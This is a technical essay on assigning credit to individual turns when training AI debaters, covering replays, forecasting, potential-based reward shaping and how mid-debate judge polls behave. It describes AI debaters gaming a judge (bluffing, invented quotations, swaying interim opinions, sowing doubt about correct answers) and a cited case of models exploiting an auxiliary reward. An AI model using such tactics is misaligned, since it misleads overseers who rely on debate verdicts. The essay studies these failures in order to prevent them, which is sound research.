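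Prefix-then-diverge also compares critiques more fairly than a group of whole debates does, because all of Bob's critiques in a group address the same solution. If Alice answered 25 and Bob loses every time, his critiques all get the same reward, so with a group baseline none of them is reinforced or punished.

Fixing the history can remove only a small part of the noise. In turn 4 of the primes debate, Bob may or may not thank the judge. If he still gives the factors in turn 2 of one debate in ten, his reward has a variance of 0.2475 across whole debates. Whether he gave the factors accounts for 0.0225 of that, and luck in the verdict accounts for the other 0.225. Comparing different closings after the same turn 2 therefore removes only 9% of the variance.

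Replays remove a larger share of the variance when the reward is an average of several votes. If all the luck comes from an inconsistent judge, averaging eight votes reduces the variance across whole debates to about 0.051. Comparing only closings that follow the same turn 2 then reduces it to 0.028, a cut of nearly half. Kenton and colleagues use both techniques.

Their estimates should be most precise for the last turn, because only the judge's votes follow it. Alice's opening solution is harder to value because each version gets only one critique, so a wrong solution can score well if that critique misses the error. The two-speech branches of Arnesen and colleagues have a similar weakness, because an opening's score depends on only two endings.

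### Replays outside debate

Replays have been used for longer in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's solution into reasoning steps and samples nine fresh continuations from each point between steps. The estimated value of each point is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer. If three of nine continuations succeed from the point before a step and eight of nine succeed from the point after it, the step's advantage is 5/9, or about 0.56. Most steps had little or no advantage, so giving every step equal credit would misplace most of it.

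VinePPO trains on the original solution and uses the extra continuations only to estimate values. Prefix-then-diverge trains on the alternatives themselves, but only at one turn. VinePPO can therefore assign separate credit to every step of a single solution, but it has to generate many continuations that the model never learns from directly.

Running the extra continuations slowed each training iteration but reduced the total time needed to match the best accuracy of PPO, a standard method that uses a second network to forecast rewards. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth as many steps and a third of the time, and the larger model did so in about 2.8 times fewer steps and two thirds of the time. Kazemnejad and colleagues'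 method also outperformed two methods that give every part of a solution the same credit. Its accuracy improved as the number of continuations per point rose from one to three and then nine.

But if none of the continuations succeeds, every estimated value is zero, and so is every advantage. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) considers VinePPO, among other methods, for this situation.

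The closest parallel to debate's multiple speakers is work by Chen and colleagues on cooperating AI agents. In their main experiment, one agent wrote a plan for solving a mathematics problem and another wrote the solution. For each problem, they sampled two plans and continued each with four solutions. They compared these replays with eight separate runs in which both agents shared one score for the result. Replays raised accuracy on a standard set of competition problems to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for the shared score. They also required only ten messages per problem (two plans and eight solutions), compared with sixteen for the separate runs.

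This is the best evidence that replays could help in debate, because the comparison held the number of finished runs fixed. But the two agents worked toward the same result, and a program checked their answers. In a debate, the opponent tries to undo the effect of each good turn, and the judge can reward a bad one.

### Half a refutation

The action value of a turn depends on what the debaters do afterwards. Suppose Bob uses turn 2 to say that 91 doesn't belong on Alice's list, but doesn't explain why. The judge isn't convinced unless Bob spells out 7 × 13 in turn 4, which he currently does 20% of the time. If he wins 90% of the debates in which he spells it out and 40% of the others, the measured value of naming 91 is

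0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

A vague complaint about the layout is worth 0.40, so Bob gets almost no extra credit in the replay for finding the exact location of the error. The estimate is still correct, because naming 91 does little to help a debater who usually fails to follow up.

The gap of 0.10 is also hard to measure. We would need nearly 200 replays of each version to bring the typical error down to half the gap, compared with about five for the gap of 0.50 when Bob gives the factors immediately. In a group of eight, the verdicts would often favour the complaint.

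Training can overcome this problem because turn 4 gets much clearer credit. Once Bob has named 91, his position is worth 0.50, so spelling out the factors has an advantage of +0.40 and failing to do so has an advantage of −0.10. If he learns to spell them out 80% of the time, the value of naming 91 in turn 2 rises to 0.80, so learning at turn 4 strengthens the credit for turn 2. But Bob can only practise spelling out the factors in debates where he has already named 91. If he rarely names it, most replays of turn 4 start from a position where the follow-up would make no sense. He then learns the follow-up slowly, and until he learns it, naming 91 gets little credit.

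Chen and colleagues measured a similar loss of signal in teams with more agents. They took four versions of a team's opening message, replayed each four times, and checked whether two halves of the replays ranked the versions in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The noise roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the drop in the variance of the messages' true values, from 0.077 to 0.003, mattered far more. The correlation depends on how much the opening message still affects the result after everyone else has spoken, not only on the number of agents or turns, since a workflow with four turns scored 0.46 and a chain of three agents only 0.16.

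A different player could finish the debate. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) study this option for mathematical reasoning in *Rewarding Progress*. They measure a step's advantage by how much it helps a separate model, called the prover, reach the right answer. They point out that using the model's own advantages as an extra reward leads to the same updates as the outcome reward alone, because a policy gradient already contains them, but that advantages measured with a different prover can add new information.

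The prover must not be too good. Suppose an expert takes over from Bob after turn 2. The expert will explain the factors if Bob has named 91, but will find the error alone if Bob has only complained about the layout. The expert wins 90% of the time in both cases, so the measured difference is zero. Now suppose the prover is only moderately better than Bob, and spells out the factors 80% of the time after Bob has named 91 but 10% of the time otherwise. Its win rates are then 80% and 45%, so using it as the prover would reward Bob for a good start that he can't yet finish. Setlur and colleagues found that very weak provers are uninformative too, though a prover somewhat weaker than the model in training can still help.

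They trained another model to predict the prover's progress and added its predictions to the outcome reward. Compared with models trained on the outcome reward alone, their models needed five to six times fewer samples and became more than 6% more accurate. In debate, the trainer would have to choose a stand-in for Alice as well. A weak stand-in would let invented errors pass, making them look valuable, while a very persuasive one might convince the judge to reject a true refutation.

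The same problem arises in ordinary self-play, where the opponent keeps changing. An invented quotation may have a high value today because Alice hasn't learned to challenge it, and a low value next week once she has. Likewise, the value of naming 91 is undefined until we specify who plays the remaining turns. Zhang argues that any claim about credit should specify both the alternative action and how play continues afterwards, since different choices define different quantities.

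### The price of longer debates

How much the models must write to replay a debate depends on where it branches. The table shows how many turns they must write for one question if the debaters alternate and Bob speaks second. "Every turn" means that the models write seven alternatives to the original at each turn and continue the debate from each alternative to the end.

| Method | 4-turn debate | 10-turn debate | 20-turn debate |
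|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight separate debates | 32 | 80 | 160 |
| Eight versions of one random turn (average) | 22 | 49 | 94 |
| Two versions of each of Bob's turns | 9 | 93 | 3,069 |
| Eight versions of every turn | 74 | 395 | 1,490 |

Arnesen and colleagues branched in two at each of Bob's turns in short debates, where this takes little compute. But the number of endings doubles each time Bob speaks. In a twenty-turn debate he speaks ten times, so the judge would have to read 1,024 finished debates. The work of replaying every turn separately grows more slowly, roughly with the square of the debate's length.

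Branching at one random turn requires less writing than eight separate debates, but it trains only that turn, while the separate debates provide some signal for every turn. In a twenty-turn debate, the program would choose any given turn for only 5% of questions. Covering all twenty turns once would require about 1,870 written turns, more than replaying every turn of a single debate would require, though the histories would be more varied.

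A trainer could also reduce the noise by using the same computing power to run more whole debates. Replays are a better use of it when earlier turns cause much of the variation in the result, as they do when Alice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When most of the variation comes from the judge, collecting extra votes on finished debates takes less computing power, because the debaters don't have to write anything new.

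Neither debate study compared replays with plain final rewards, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison since. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training that had no critic, but they used prefix-then-diverge in all their multi-turn runs. The gains from VinePPO and from cooperating agents make an improvement plausible, but they don't show how large it would be when the result depends on an opponent and a fallible judge. A fair test would train two debaters, one with replays and one without, using the same number of written turns and judge votes, and then count how often each finds a real error.

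## When can turn rewards be added without changing the winning strategy?

A replay measures a turn by playing the rest of the debate again, sometimes many times. Forecasting takes less compute because the debaters don't have to write anything more. A model reads the unfinished debate and estimates Bob's chance of winning before and after a turn, and the turn's credit is the change in that estimate. If the estimate is 0.3 before Bob gives the factors of 91 and 0.8 afterwards, the turn gets a credit of +0.5.

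Bob may learn to raise the forecast rather than to win. Whether he does depends on how the trainer adds up the credits. Some methods leave the best strategy unchanged, however bad the forecasts are, while others reward Bob for impressing the judge early even if he later loses.

### Forecasting the verdict

A value estimate is a forecast of the final reward from an unfinished debate, so it estimates V(s) without any replays. It can be trained on finished debates alone, just as AlphaZero's network is trained on finished games. For every position, the network produces a number v, and training reduces (z − v)², where z is the final result of the game. The squared error is smallest when v equals the average result from positions like the current one. Silver and colleagues used these forecasts to guide the program's search but never added them to the score, so AlphaZero got no reward for reaching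 a position the network overrated unless it went on to win.

Temporal-difference learning trains the forecasts by moving each one towards the next:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)].

Here α is a small step size, and after the last turn the verdict replaces the next forecast. Suppose the forecast is 0.6 before Bob's last turn, and he wins. With α = 0.1, that forecast rises to 0.64. In the next similar debate, the forecast one turn earlier moves towards this higher number, so the effect of the win travels backwards one turn per debate. That is quick enough for four turns, but *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct the initial error can grow exponentially with the delay.

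The difference in the square brackets is the error in the earlier forecast, but it can also serve as credit for the turn between the two forecasts. The usual notation adds any reward rₜ that the debater receives at that turn:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that with exact forecasts, δₜ equals the turn's advantage on average. In turn 2, Bob gets +0.45 for the factors and −0.05 for anything else. A final reward would give him the same credit on average, but with added randomness from the verdict. If the trainer takes one more forecast after turn 4, just before the judge rules, Bob's thanks get exactly zero credit because they don't change the forecast.

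In the ten-turn debate with nine idle turns, the variance of the update would fall from 0.58 to about 0.014, so Bob would need about a fortieth as many debates. This calculation assumes perfect forecasts, but real ones have errors.

### Moving a late reward forward

RUDDER, short for Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards, turns predictions into rewards. At each step of an episode, a network predicts the final reward. The difference between two consecutive predictions becomes the reward for the step between them. The last prediction may not match the actual result, so a correcting reward at the end makes up the gap. The total then equals the original reward in every episode, so the best strategies stay the same.

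The aim is to make the expected sum of later rewards zero, so that the learner can compare actions by their immediate rewards alone. This works only if the predictions are exact. If they are inexact, the best strategies remain the same for a learner that also counts the later rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a task in which only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair of moves lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, while any other pair gained 50 immediately and nothing later. The right pair resembles a refutation that looks unimpressive at first but wins the debate later. RUDDER learned the right moves much faster than the alternatives, which included temporal-difference methods. The benefit was smaller on 52 Atari games. Adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score on 29 games and lowered it on the other 23, although the gains were large on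 some games with long delays.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn of spurious rewards. If the prediction changes when nothing else has, the step gets undeserved credit or blame. They preferred a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, because its predictions tend to stay the same until something important happens. A network that makes a fresh prediction at every step is more prone to these errors. A language model that rereads the whole debate after each turn seems closer to the second kind. It might give Bob 0.62 before he thanks the judge and 0.55 afterwards for no good reason.

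### Why differences cancel

Reward shaping means adding rewards to speed up learning, and it easily goes wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for heading towards a goal. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus each time it headed towards the goal, because there was no penalty for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the remedy in 1999. They gave each state a number, called its potential, and made the extra reward for each step equal to the change in potential. Moving toward the goal then earns a bonus, and moving back loses the same amount. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of their proof for tasks that end, which is the version that applies to debate.

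Let s₀ be the position before anyone has spoken and s_N the finished debate. Let Φ(s) be the potential of position s, which could be any number that depends on the transcript. The debater receives the final reward R plus Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) for every turn, including the opponent's. The total is

R + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = R + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If we set the potential of every finished debate to zero, the total is R − Φ(s₀). The debaters can't affect Φ(s₀), because it depends only on the question. Every strategy's average total therefore falls by the same constant, so the best strategy stays the best.

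The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate. Its values could even be random, as long as each position has one value, used both for the turn that reaches the position and for the turn that leaves it. If the learner discounts later rewards by a factor γ, the extra reward has to be γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), with the same γ.

Suppose we use the judge's interim probability that Bob will win as his potential. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3 when Alice gives her list of primes. Bob names the factors, which raises it to 0.8, and Alice's insistence that she checked the list lowers it to 0.6. Bob then closes and wins, which scores 1. The changes are

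−0.2, +0.5, −0.2, +0.4,

and they add up to 0.5. The last change is the reward of 1 for winning, plus the drop in potential from 0.6 to zero. If the probability had instead run 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 before Bob won, the changes would have been +0.4, −0.8, +0.1 and +0.8, which also add up to 0.5. Any debate that Bob loses adds up to −0.5. RUDDER would give the same four rewards if its predictions matched the judge's probabilities, apart from a constant for the starting forecast.

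Adding up the probabilities themselves can change which strategy gets the highest reward. In the debate above, Bob would receive 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 for the interim judgements and 1 for winning, or 2.7 in total. If he is instead stuck at 0.3 until he names the factors in turn 4 and wins, he gets 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.9. If he impresses the judge with an invented quotation in turn 2 but eventually loses, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.95 and 0.9, for a total of 2.15. So he gets a higher reward for losing after a long lead than for winning from behind. If the debaters could choose when to stop, he would also have a reason to keep talking whenever he was ahead.

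The requirement that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two ways to finish a task, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, a learner that keeps these potentials gets 1,000 for the first ending and 110 for the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward. In debate, the same mistake could happen if a quick judge supplied the interim probabilities and a more careful judge gave the verdict. Suppose the quick judge puts the chance of winning at 0.6 after an honest closing that actually wins 70% of the time, and at 0.95 after a flashy closing that wins 50% of the time. If the trainer keeps the quick judge's last probability as the final potential, the flashy closing earns 1.45 and the honest one 1.30, before subtracting the constant. If the final potential is zero,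 the honest closing earns 0.7 and the flashy one 0.5.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse, that differences of a potential are the only extra rewards of this type that preserve the best strategies in every possible task, apart from rescaling the original reward. Another kind of turn reward might be harmless in a particular debate, but we would have to know a lot about the judge and the debaters to be sure.

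### Two debaters

Bob's best strategy in a debate depends on Alice's, so the theorem has to consider both players' strategies together. The natural thing to preserve is the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based rewards leave this set unchanged. If we hold Alice's strategy fixed, she is part of Bob's environment, so the proof for one player applies and his best replies stay the same. The same is true for Alice if we hold Bob's strategy fixed.

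Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that the result holds even when each player has a different potential. They also show that it can fail for any other form of turn reward.

The equilibria stay the same, but learning may reach a different one. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a game in which two cooperating players could take a safe route worth 9 points, or a risky route worth 10 if they then made matching choices and −10 if they didn't. Without extra rewards, the players learned the 10-point solution 72% of the time. With a helpful potential this rose to 100%, and with a misleading one it fell to zero and they settled on the safe route. The players never learned to mismatch consistently under the misleading potential, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. They did learn to mismatch when given a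 plain bonus for reaching the mismatched state.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give a player the same expected payoff, so shaping can't steer Bob to one in which he wins less often. Shaping could still affect what the judge reads, since two strategies with the same win rate might differ in how clearly they explain the error. The theorem also applies only to equilibria, which real training may never reach.

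For the turn rewards themselves to be zero-sum, Alice must lose whatever Bob gains at every turn. If Φ_A and Φ_B are their potentials, the two extra rewards for a turn add up to

[Φ_A(sₜ₊₁) + Φ_B(sₜ₊₁)] − [Φ_A(sₜ) + Φ_B(sₜ)].

This is zero at every turn only if Φ_A + Φ_B never changes. Since both potentials end at zero, their sum must always be zero, so Φ_A = −Φ_B. When a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the probabilities p and 1 − p also work. They add up to 1 until the end, when both drop to zero and the combined drop cancels the one point the winner receives.

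If the two debaters' potentials are unrelated, their total rewards for a whole debate still add up to a fixed number, so one can gain overall only if the other loses. But both may gain from the same turn. This is harmless if training uses the totals. If training uses each turn's reward separately, Alice and Bob could both be rewarded for an exchange that settles nothing.

The sum no longer cancels if each debater gets credit only for the changes during their own turns. This mistake is more tempting because the rule seems fair, as Bob doesn't write Alice's replies. Suppose Alice's opening leaves Bob at 0.3, and he names the factors immediately. He rises to 0.9, stays there through Alice's reply, and wins. His own turns earn 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Now suppose he bluffs his way to 0.9, falls to 0.2 when Alice exposes the bluff, and then names the factors and wins. His own turns earn 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4,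 so he gets twice as much for bluffing first and saving the refutation. If the changes during Alice's turn also count, he gets 0.7 either way.

### Credit for one turn or for everything after it

So far the argument has concerned totals for a whole debate, but a policy gradient needs a number for each turn. Suppose that number is the sum of all the changes from that turn to the end. By the same cancellation, it is

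R − Φ(sₜ).

This is the final reward minus Φ(sₜ), the interim judgement just before the turn. Bob's turn cannot affect Φ(sₜ), so Φ(sₜ) is only a baseline. The average update is the same as with a final reward, and Bob has no new incentive to please the judge early.

The benefit is limited for the same reason. An exact forecast used as a baseline removes the variation that earlier turns caused, much as a replay does. Earlier turns caused only 9% of the variance for Bob's closing turn in the primes debate. To get the fortyfold saving, the trainer would have to use each turn's own change and discard the later changes.

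Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, covers both choices and everything in between. Without discounting, it gives a turn the credit

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. When λ = 1, the turn gets all the later changes. When λ = 0, it gets only its own. The table applies three values of λ to the debate in which the judge's probabilities for Bob ran 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and he won. Each credit is from the speaker's point of view, so a fall in Bob's probability counts in Alice's favour.

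| Turn | Bob's probability | Own change (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | All later changes (λ = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Alice lists 91 as prime | 0.5 → 0.3 | +0.2 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 2. Bob names the factors | 0.3 → 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 3. Alice insists she checked | 0.8 → 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4. Bob closes and wins | 0.6 → 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

Bob's credits look sensible under all three, but Alice's show the danger of crediting a turn only with its own change in the judge's probability. Her false list lost her the debate, but it persuaded the judge at the time, so its own change is +0.2. Her empty assurance in turn 3 also has a change of +0.2. If she trains on these numbers, she learns to sound right just long enough to raise the judge's next estimate. With all the later changes included, both turns get negative credit.

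The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the winning strategy stays the same when each turn is trained only on its own change in the judge's opinion, because the theorem assumes a learner that maximises the total reward. Training each turn this way is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so later rewards are ignored. The extra reward that the theorem allows, γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), then reduces to −Φ(sₜ), which is the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover Φ(sₜ₊₁), the judge's opinion after the turn, which is the part that a debater can influence.

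A perfect forecast would still make λ = 0 safe. It would show that Alice's list gave her a small advantage if Bob often finds the error, or a large one if he rarely does. But an interim judgement usually reflects only the debate so far. A judge who says "0.3 for Bob" after turn 1 may mean that Alice seems right at that point, while a value estimate should also allow for what Bob is likely to say next. So a judge can assess the existing evidence reasonably and still forecast the verdict poorly.

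When Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk using inaccurate forecasts, counting only the immediate change gave excessive bias and poor performance. A two-legged robot did best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, which keeps most of the later changes but fades out the most distant. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because more data reduces noise, while a biased method can settle on a bad strategy however much data it has.

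Those values of λ don't apply to debate unless the steps are comparable. If one step is a whole turn, λ = 0.95 hardly differs from 1 in a four-turn debate. But a trainer might treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step. With λ = 0.95, a change 100 tokens later would then count for only 0.6% of its size, so Alice's next speech would have almost no effect on Bob's credit for his previous speech.

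One compromise is to measure Bob's credit from the start of one of his turns to the start of his next, so that it includes Alice's reply. Suppose his invented quotation raises the judge's probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and Alice's reply lowers it to 0.1. Bob would get +0.5 for the quotation alone, but he gets −0.2 when her reply is included. This helps only if Alice notices the trick and the judge understands her objection without another exchange.

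### Wrong forecasts and changing opponents

A bad potential doesn't change the best strategy, but it can make that strategy much harder to find. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which considers using a language model's opinions as the potential, notes that a bad one can slow learning by an arbitrarily large amount and direct exploration away from the useful options. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several learning methods that store estimates of action values, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting with different estimates, so a bad potential is like starting with bad estimates.

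An inaccurate forecast adds noise to a policy gradient that uses all the later changes, but it doesn't change the average update. Suppose the interim judge always gives Bob 0.95 before his closing turn, although he wins only 45% of the time. His credit for that turn then averages −0.5 whether or not he thanks the judge, so the average update to his thanks is still zero. But the variance of that update doubles, from about 0.062 to 0.124 per debate, so this forecast is worse than subtracting Bob's average reward. If training uses only each turn's own change, forecasting errors can push Bob in the wrong direction, and running more debates won't fix that.

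Debate makes accurate forecasting harder because both sides keep learning. Suppose Alice used to let invented quotations pass, and the forecaster learned from those debates to raise Bob's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8 whenever he invents one. Alice has since learned to expose nine inventions out of ten, so Bob now wins only one time in ten when he invents one. If Bob is trained on the immediate change in the forecast, he still gets +0.5 for each invention until the forecaster catches up. Training him on the sum of all changes from that turn to the verdict gives him an average of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the inventions become less likely straight away.

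The forecaster has to keep learning too, so the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that both the one-player and the multi-player guarantees still hold if each difference uses the potentials recorded when the learner visited the states. The number recorded after turn 2 must therefore be the starting point for turn 3. Suppose a trainer records 0.8 after turn 2, updates the forecaster, and recalculates the same position as 0.7 before scoring turn 3. The two numbers don't cancel, and Bob keeps an extra 0.1 that has nothing to do with the verdict. Asking a noisy judge to score the same transcript again causes a similar mismatch. Asking once and storing the answer is safer and takes less work.

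Updating the forecaster on a batch of debates before calculating that batch's credits causes another problem. In the extreme case, the forecaster would memorise the results and give Bob a probability of 1 throughout every debate he won. The probability would never change, so no turn would get any credit. Schulman and colleagues therefore calculate the credits first.

### Dividing turn rewards by their spread

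Many training methods divide rewards by their standard deviation. With a final reward, this changes how much weight each question gets, but with turn rewards it can completely undo the safeguards that keep those rewards from changing the winning strategy.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. Language models carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next and received an extra reward of 0.1 times the change in the prediction's accuracy since the previous step. These extra rewards cancelled when summed, so they could change the total for a whole task by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success, and should have barely mattered.

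Yet training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both this reward and the usual division by the standard deviation. In the household tasks, the models found situations in which nothing surprising happened and stayed there, so their predictions became almost perfectly accurate while their success rate fell to about zero.

The cause was how the training method scaled rewards. It pooled the rewards of all the steps in a group of attempts, subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation. When every attempt in a group failed, most of the remaining variation came from the small extra rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation made them as large as a normal training signal. Reducing their weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference, because the standard deviation shrank by the same factor. When Wang removed only the division, the models performed about as well as those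 trained without the extra rewards.

The shaping theorem didn't strictly apply, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions as well as the state of the task. But the runs without the division used the same potential and didn't collapse, so the division was necessary for the collapse.

The same thing could easily happen in debate. Suppose Alice's answer is right, and Bob loses all eight debates in a group. His turn rewards have a weight of only 0.01. In four debates, his critique raises the judge's probability for his side by 0.3, which gives him a reward of 0.003. In the other four, it lowers that probability by 0.1, which gives him −0.001. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.002, so after normalisation his credits are +1 and −1. He would get the same credits for four wins and four losses, so he would learn at full strength to make the judge doubt a correct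 answer.

Adding up the later rewards avoids much of this problem. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses a method that standardises every turn reward in a group with the same mean and standard deviation, then sums each turn's later rewards. With a fixed number of turns and large groups, this changes the size of the average update but not its direction. If Bob loses every debate in the group, the later changes in the forecast from any position add up to minus the forecast at that position, whatever he writes next. Dividing by a small standard deviation can still magnify the noise, but it doesn't systematically reward him for winning over the judge halfway through.

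The shared standard deviation is essential. Suppose the trainer instead calculates a separate one for each turn, so the changes in turns 1 and 2 count double. In the primes debate, Bob's total becomes −0.4 + 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the judge had stayed at 0.5 until ruling for him, his total would have been 0.5. The same win now gives Bob different totals because the judge's opinion after turn 2 no longer cancels.

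Even subtracting a shared mean can change the winning strategy if the debaters decide how long to continue. When Bob is losing most debates, the average change in his probability is negative. Subtracting that average adds a small bonus to every turn, so he can raise his total reward by dragging out the debate.

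## Can a judge tell in mid-debate which turn matters?

Someone has to supply the numbers for turn rewards. In the example so far, the judge's probability for Bob simply rose when he named the factors of 91. A real judge has to work out mid-debate how much the latest statement has settled.

### A separate agent for every turn

Irving and colleagues considered having the judge pick a winner for every step of the debate. At step n, a new pair of agents, Aliceₙ and Bobₙ, would make one statement each, replacing the usual two debaters who each speak many times. The judge would read all the pairs and decide who won each one, so each agent would be rewarded or penalized only for its own statement.

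The advantage they saw is that Alice₇ has no motive to defend a lie or a slip by Alice₂. In the primes debate, admitting that 91 isn't prime would lose the ordinary Alice the debate, so she insists that she checked her list. A separate agent would lose nothing by admitting it, and might win its own contest for saying something useful and true. But the separation also removes a motive worth keeping, since Alice₇ gains nothing by setting up an argument for Alice₉ to make.

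Their main objection is that the judge may be unable to assess individual turns, just as an amateur who can score a game of Go will struggle to pick out the mistakes "even once the whole game is known". They also note that games with many players are harder to analyse, and that the most impressive training results have come from two-player self-play. The many-agent version is at least as general as ordinary debate, because a judge can reproduce ordinary debate by giving every Alice the same score. Whether different scores would be an improvement depends on how well the judge can assess a single turn.

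### How a judge's opinion moves

The holiday example shows how unstable that assessment can be. Suppose we ask the traveller after each statement how likely Bob's suggestion, Bali, is to be the better one. The answer might be 0.7 after Bob names Bali, 0.1 after Alice says that the passport won't arrive in time, and 0.8 after Bob mentions the expedited service. Each answer is sensible given what the traveller has heard, yet the traveller favours a different suggestion each time. If each speaker's reward were the immediate change in their favour, Alice would get +0.6 for an objection that Bob can answer in one sentence.

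Irving and colleagues proposed polling the judge for a different purpose, to test whether a debate converges. If new statements still swing the judge from side to side at the end, the debate has failed. This use is safer because nobody's reward depends on the poll.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, polled judges in real debates. Two people, usually from a university debate team, argued for different answers to a question about a short story that the judge couldn't read. The judge gave a probability for each answer before the debate and after every round, and chose when to stop. The judge's score was

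log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p was the final probability of the right answer and t was the number of times the judge had asked for another round.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people, which lasted 2.7 rounds on average. But they gained only 0.09 bits per round. A judge who went from 50% confidence in the right answer to certainty would gain one bit. In 87 debates with GPT-4 as both debaters, judges were right 78% of the time, but the gain per round was zero after rounding. Judges can be right this often and gain so little because the measure is logarithmic, so a confident mistake loses many bits and a few of them can cancel many modest gains.

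The probabilities did carry information. Across all rounds of the human debates, judges who were less than 90% confident tended to be right more often than they expected, while those above 90% were overconfident. Some of the worst judgements came just after a persuasive turn. Of the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in the wrong verdict, 25% stopped after one round and 8% stopped immediately after the judge changed their mind. These are only about eight debates, but in all of them the judge ended the debate before the reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after any such change of mind. An immediate turn reward would have rewarded the debater for changing the judge's mind.

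Most studies poll judges only before and after a debate, so they can't show which turn helped. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after each debater had spoken three times. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) collected 448 judgements of AI debates about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, but only about a quarter of the judges changed their answer. A mid-debate poll that asked only which answer the judge preferred would therefore often show no change, so it would need to ask how confident the judge was.

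A judge can sometimes predict the final verdict from the opening statements. In the three pairings where a critic helped the judge, Elasky and colleagues found that verdicts based on the opening statements matched verdicts on the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

Polling can also change the verdict. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 mock jurors four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. Jurors who estimated the probability of guilt after every piece finished at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Jurors who gave estimates only after each side's full case showed no significant effect of order. Earlier research on order effects is mixed, but this result is a good reason to have different people answer the polls and give the verdict.

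An AI judge is easy to poll mid-debate, because one copy can read the unfinished transcript while another reads only the complete debate. The polled copy should probably also be kept out of the conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that AI models that were argued with over five turns held the same position in the first and last turns of only 31.5% of conversations.

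The debaters would make poor substitutes for the judge. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes a test of 28 debates in which AI debaters repeatedly stated how confident they were of winning. Their average confidence rose from 49.7% at the start to 58.6% in the closing statements, although only half of them could win.

### What immediate rewards would teach

If a trainer nevertheless rewards each turn for its immediate effect on the judge, the most obvious danger is rewarding rhetoric that works only until somebody answers it. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 try to change people's minds and asked them to report their belief after each message. Of 84 people whose responses they grouped by pattern, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a long way early on and then drifted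 partly back, even though no opponent was arguing with GPT-5. An immediate reward would have credited the early messages with more change than lasted.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports a similar pattern among AI agents debating American politics. In the first rounds, the agents' attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but this effect had largely disappeared by the closing remarks.

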